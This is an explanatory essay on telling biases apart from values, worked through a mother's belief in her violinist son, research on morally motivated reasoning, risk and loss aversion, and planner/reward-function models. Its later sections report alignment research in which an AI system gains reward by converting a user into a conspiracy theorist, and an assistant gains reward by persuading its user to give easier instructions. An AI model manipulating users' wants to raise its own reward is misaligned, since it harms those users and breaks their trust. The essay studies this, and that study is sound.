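The mother might admit that she is biased and say that a good mother believes in her child. Psychologists have generally assumed that people don't think this way about themselves, and that anyone who noticed a bias in their own reasoning would try to correct it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023) tested this assumption in a series of experiments. Cusimano and Lombrozo call a belief biased if its drawbacks or benefits, and not only its accuracy, affect whether somebody holds it.

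In their first two studies, 122 and then 225 adults in the United States answered questions online about propositions such as "God exists" and whether people get what they deserve. They rated the evidence for each proposition and how morally good it was to believe it. People felt justified in believing morally good propositions even when they thought they lacked evidence for them. It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether the moral value led to the belief, because believing something may also make it seem morally good.

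In the later studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo induced the bias themselves, using beliefs that might be disrespectful or risky to hold. Participants noticed that morality had influenced their judgement but still considered their reasoning ideal. They also didn't see more moral bias in others than in themselves, although people usually see more bias in others. An earlier set of studies, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that people apply similar standards to others, demanding less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones and sometimes thinking that somebody ought to hold a belief despite poor evidence.

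This is a problem for anyone who defines a bias as something a person would be glad to lose. By that test, the mother's optimism is one of her values. But her endorsement shows only that she values the belief, not that its value to her outweighs the losses it causes. Suppose believing in her son is worth 30 to her in itself, but leads her to make the full sacrifice for the lessons, which loses her 40 on average. By her own standards, she would be better off by 10 without the belief. If it were worth 45 to her, she would be better off by 5 with it.

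She also can't easily compare these figures, because as long as she thinks his chance is 50%, the lessons seem worth the full 50 and she seems to lose nothing by believing it. We should therefore trust people's endorsement of a bias more when the bias doesn't affect their view of the harm it does. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people ought to be biased, and their experiments don't show whether participants would still endorse a bias after seeing what they had lost by it.

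### Taste or error in four cases

*Terminal Bias*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, looks for a general rule to separate biases from values. It first proposes that a tendency is a bias if we know why people evolved it and can think of something that would do its job better. The post applies this to the desire to punish, which may have evolved because punishing cheats kept groups cooperating. It favors a two-month course over prison for a murderer if the course could reliably reform them.

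Love would also count as a bias by this test, since it too has an evolutionary history and some cleverer strategy might serve its purpose better. To avoid dismissing love, the post proposes a continuum on which a tendency is more of a bias the more it undermines a person's other values. One reader replied that they had made career sacrifices for love and didn't regret them. Every value requires sacrifices, so sacrifices alone can't tell us which tendencies are errors. For each tendency, it is more informative to ask what the person cares about and what they have misjudged.

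**Risk aversion.** Turning down a gamble can be a matter of taste when extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot. Suppose someone has £100,000 and values wealth at its square root, in thousands of pounds. A coin toss that would win them £44,000 or lose them £36,000 has an average gain of £4,000. Its value to them is

½ × √144 + ½ × √64 = ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10 = √100,

exactly the value of not playing. They lose nothing by declining, and with slightly worse odds they would be right to decline.

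Avoiding risk can also be an error. *Terminal Bias* points out that making the worst outcome as good as possible saves a great deal of calculation and suits games like chess, in which an opponent is looking for your worst outcome. But rain doesn't depend on what would be worst for you, so cancelling every picnic because it could rain is an error unless getting wet really is that bad for you or the rule saves enough thought to justify the missed picnics.

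**Loss aversion.** The same person is offered a coin toss that wins £200 or loses £100. With £100,000 in the bank, they should accept under the square-root rule. But if each pound lost counts as much as 2.5 pounds gained, the toss is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, and they refuse. If they refuse the same offer 100 times, they pass up £5,000 on average. Had they accepted every time, their chance of losing money overall would have been less than one in 2,000.

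If they care only about how much money they end up with, refusing all 100 was a mistake. But if each loss would really hurt, even in the middle of a winning streak, the refusals may reflect what they want. It also matters whether they predict the pain correctly. Someone who expects to be miserable for a week after each loss but forgets it by lunchtime is wrong about their own feelings.

Many people treat impatience as an error only if it makes someone abandon a plan, such as by staying up to watch television after deciding to go to bed early. By that standard, if someone values everything 1% less for each day they have to wait, their impatience isn't an error, because their plans don't change as the time approaches. Yet they give a reward a year away only about 2.5% of the weight they would give it today. This could be a taste if they don't expect to live long or care little about their later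 self; it would be an error if they cared about next year as much as anybody but couldn't imagine it vividly. Even changing course can reflect a taste if the person values spontaneity and is glad to have dropped the plan.

*Terminal Bias* counts it as a bias to feel responsible for your family's safety but not for people being tortured in Syria. It suggests that the feeling evolved to make people act where they could make a difference. A reader asked why anyone should have to weigh everybody equally. If a mother cares more about her son than about other children, her reward function gives him more weight, and her planner has not made an error.

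Her beliefs about him are a separate matter. Suppose she helps judge a violin competition and gives his recording 9 out of 10, then later hears the same recording without knowing who is playing and gives it 7. Adding the extra 2 points was an error by her own standards if she wanted to score fairly, but a successful plan if she wanted him to win, even unfairly.

### What the planner model can represent

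The planner model can represent wants that distort beliefs, because the planner takes the reward function as its input. One of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulated already works this way, since their optimist exaggerates the chance of an outcome in proportion to how good it would be. A similar planner for the mother could use

believed odds = true odds × exp(0.022 × value of success).

The true odds of her son's success are 1 to 9. If she values his success at 100, the formula multiplies those odds by about 9, so she thinks his chance is 50%. If she values it at 50, the formula multiplies the odds by about 3, so she thinks his chance is 25%. For a stranger's child whose success is worth 0 to her, her estimate is an accurate 10%. The same planner produces all three beliefs, so the political example in Conjecture's essay doesn't refute the model.

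An observer who knew this formula could work out from her sacrifice of 50 that she values success at 100. But an observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate would infer a value of 500. Testing her on strangers' children would reinforce this mistake, because her judgement of them is perfect.

Influence in the other direction, from biases to values, causes more trouble for the model. Suppose the mother didn't care for violin music at first and would have got a reward of 1 from a concert. After she has spent five years believing in her son and sitting through his practice, a concert gives her a reward of 8. The model feeds the planner a fixed reward function, which planning cannot change.

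Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by allowing a situation to include a person's whole history. A single, fixed reward function can then assign 8 to a concert that follows five years of practice and 1 to a concert that doesn't. Ordinary values also depend on history, so this is more than a trick to save the model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of wanting to keep a promise, which makes no sense without a record of what the person promised.

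But once rewards depend on history, a perfectly rational planner can get more reward by changing what the person wants. If the mother expected to attend ten concerts, developing the taste would raise their total reward from 10 to 80, which would justify a lot of dull practice. By the same reasoning, she should take a drug that made staring at a wall worth 1,000, even if the idea horrifies her now.

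*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in AI systems that influence their users. In one example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first showing has a reward of −100. That showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one has a reward of +100. If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, it does best to convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. If it scores every moment by what he wanted at the start, it leaves him alone. But under this second rule, if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories forever.

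Both ways of scoring Bob are legitimate reward functions, and including his state of mind in the description of each situation doesn't settle which to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that it also matters what the numbers describe. If the conspiracy theories were violin music, the same numbers would describe an acquired taste, and many people would be glad that somebody had persisted. The researchers compared eight ways to define an AI system's goal when people's wants change. All eight either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or were so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

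An observer can therefore divide a person into a planner and a reward function however entangled the person's biases and values are, because every policy has compatible pairs. For the mother who now loves concerts, one pair has a reward that grew with her history. Another has a reward that stayed at 1 and a planner that makes her spend too much on tickets. An observer who calls either reward function "what she values" has to decide whether the person she became has the authority to replace the person she was. The observer didn't have to make that decision about the viewer, whose wants stayed the same while their behaviour fell short of them.

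### Settling for a partial separation

Many people who doubt that biases and values are fully distinct still think a person can separate them for a particular purpose. Conjecture recommends building consistent beliefs and values within one area, and a way to make decisions based on them. This takes time and effort, and the result may still conflict with the person's other motivations, so they have to decide where it is worth doing. For example, someone testing an idea for a tool could list who would use it before showing it to a colleague. They would still like the idea because it is theirs, but the colleague's questions would then be about the list.

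*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion about reward functions. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single set of numbers can describe what they want. The paper contrasts these decisions with having to choose between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Numbers inferred from a person's shopping would be little help with that choice.

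The paper also proposes dividing decisions into three stages instead of two. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and finally decides what to do. This helps describe an error that the two-part model handles badly. Suppose the mother thinks a violin sounds beautiful only because she knows it was expensive. The three-stage model places the mistake in her evaluation of the sound. The two-part model has to count it as either bad planning or a value, but she may plan perfectly well to get the violin for her son, and it seems wrong to record the mistake as something she wants. The paper presents the stages as a productive way to model decisions and accepts that people often skip some of them out of habit, so an observer may not find three separate steps in anyone's mind.

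Partly separating biases from values works well when a mother judges a violin competition that her son has entered. The organisers can remove most of her bias by hiding the players' names, without finding out what she values in the rest of her life. Partial separation works less well for choices between parts of life, such as whether to join the panel. She wants a fair result as a judge, but as a mother she wants her son to win. Each role can have its own reward function, but neither function covers the choice between them.

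Adding the two functions together would favour whichever role is easier to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the same problem in an AI assistant whose rewards depend on its instructions, since it could get more reward by persuading its user to give easier ones. The paper suggests ranking outcomes against each other only if they share the same sequence of contexts. The mother would then make no error whether she joins the panel or declines. That seems right if she is torn between the roles, but not if she knows that she can't score her son fairly.
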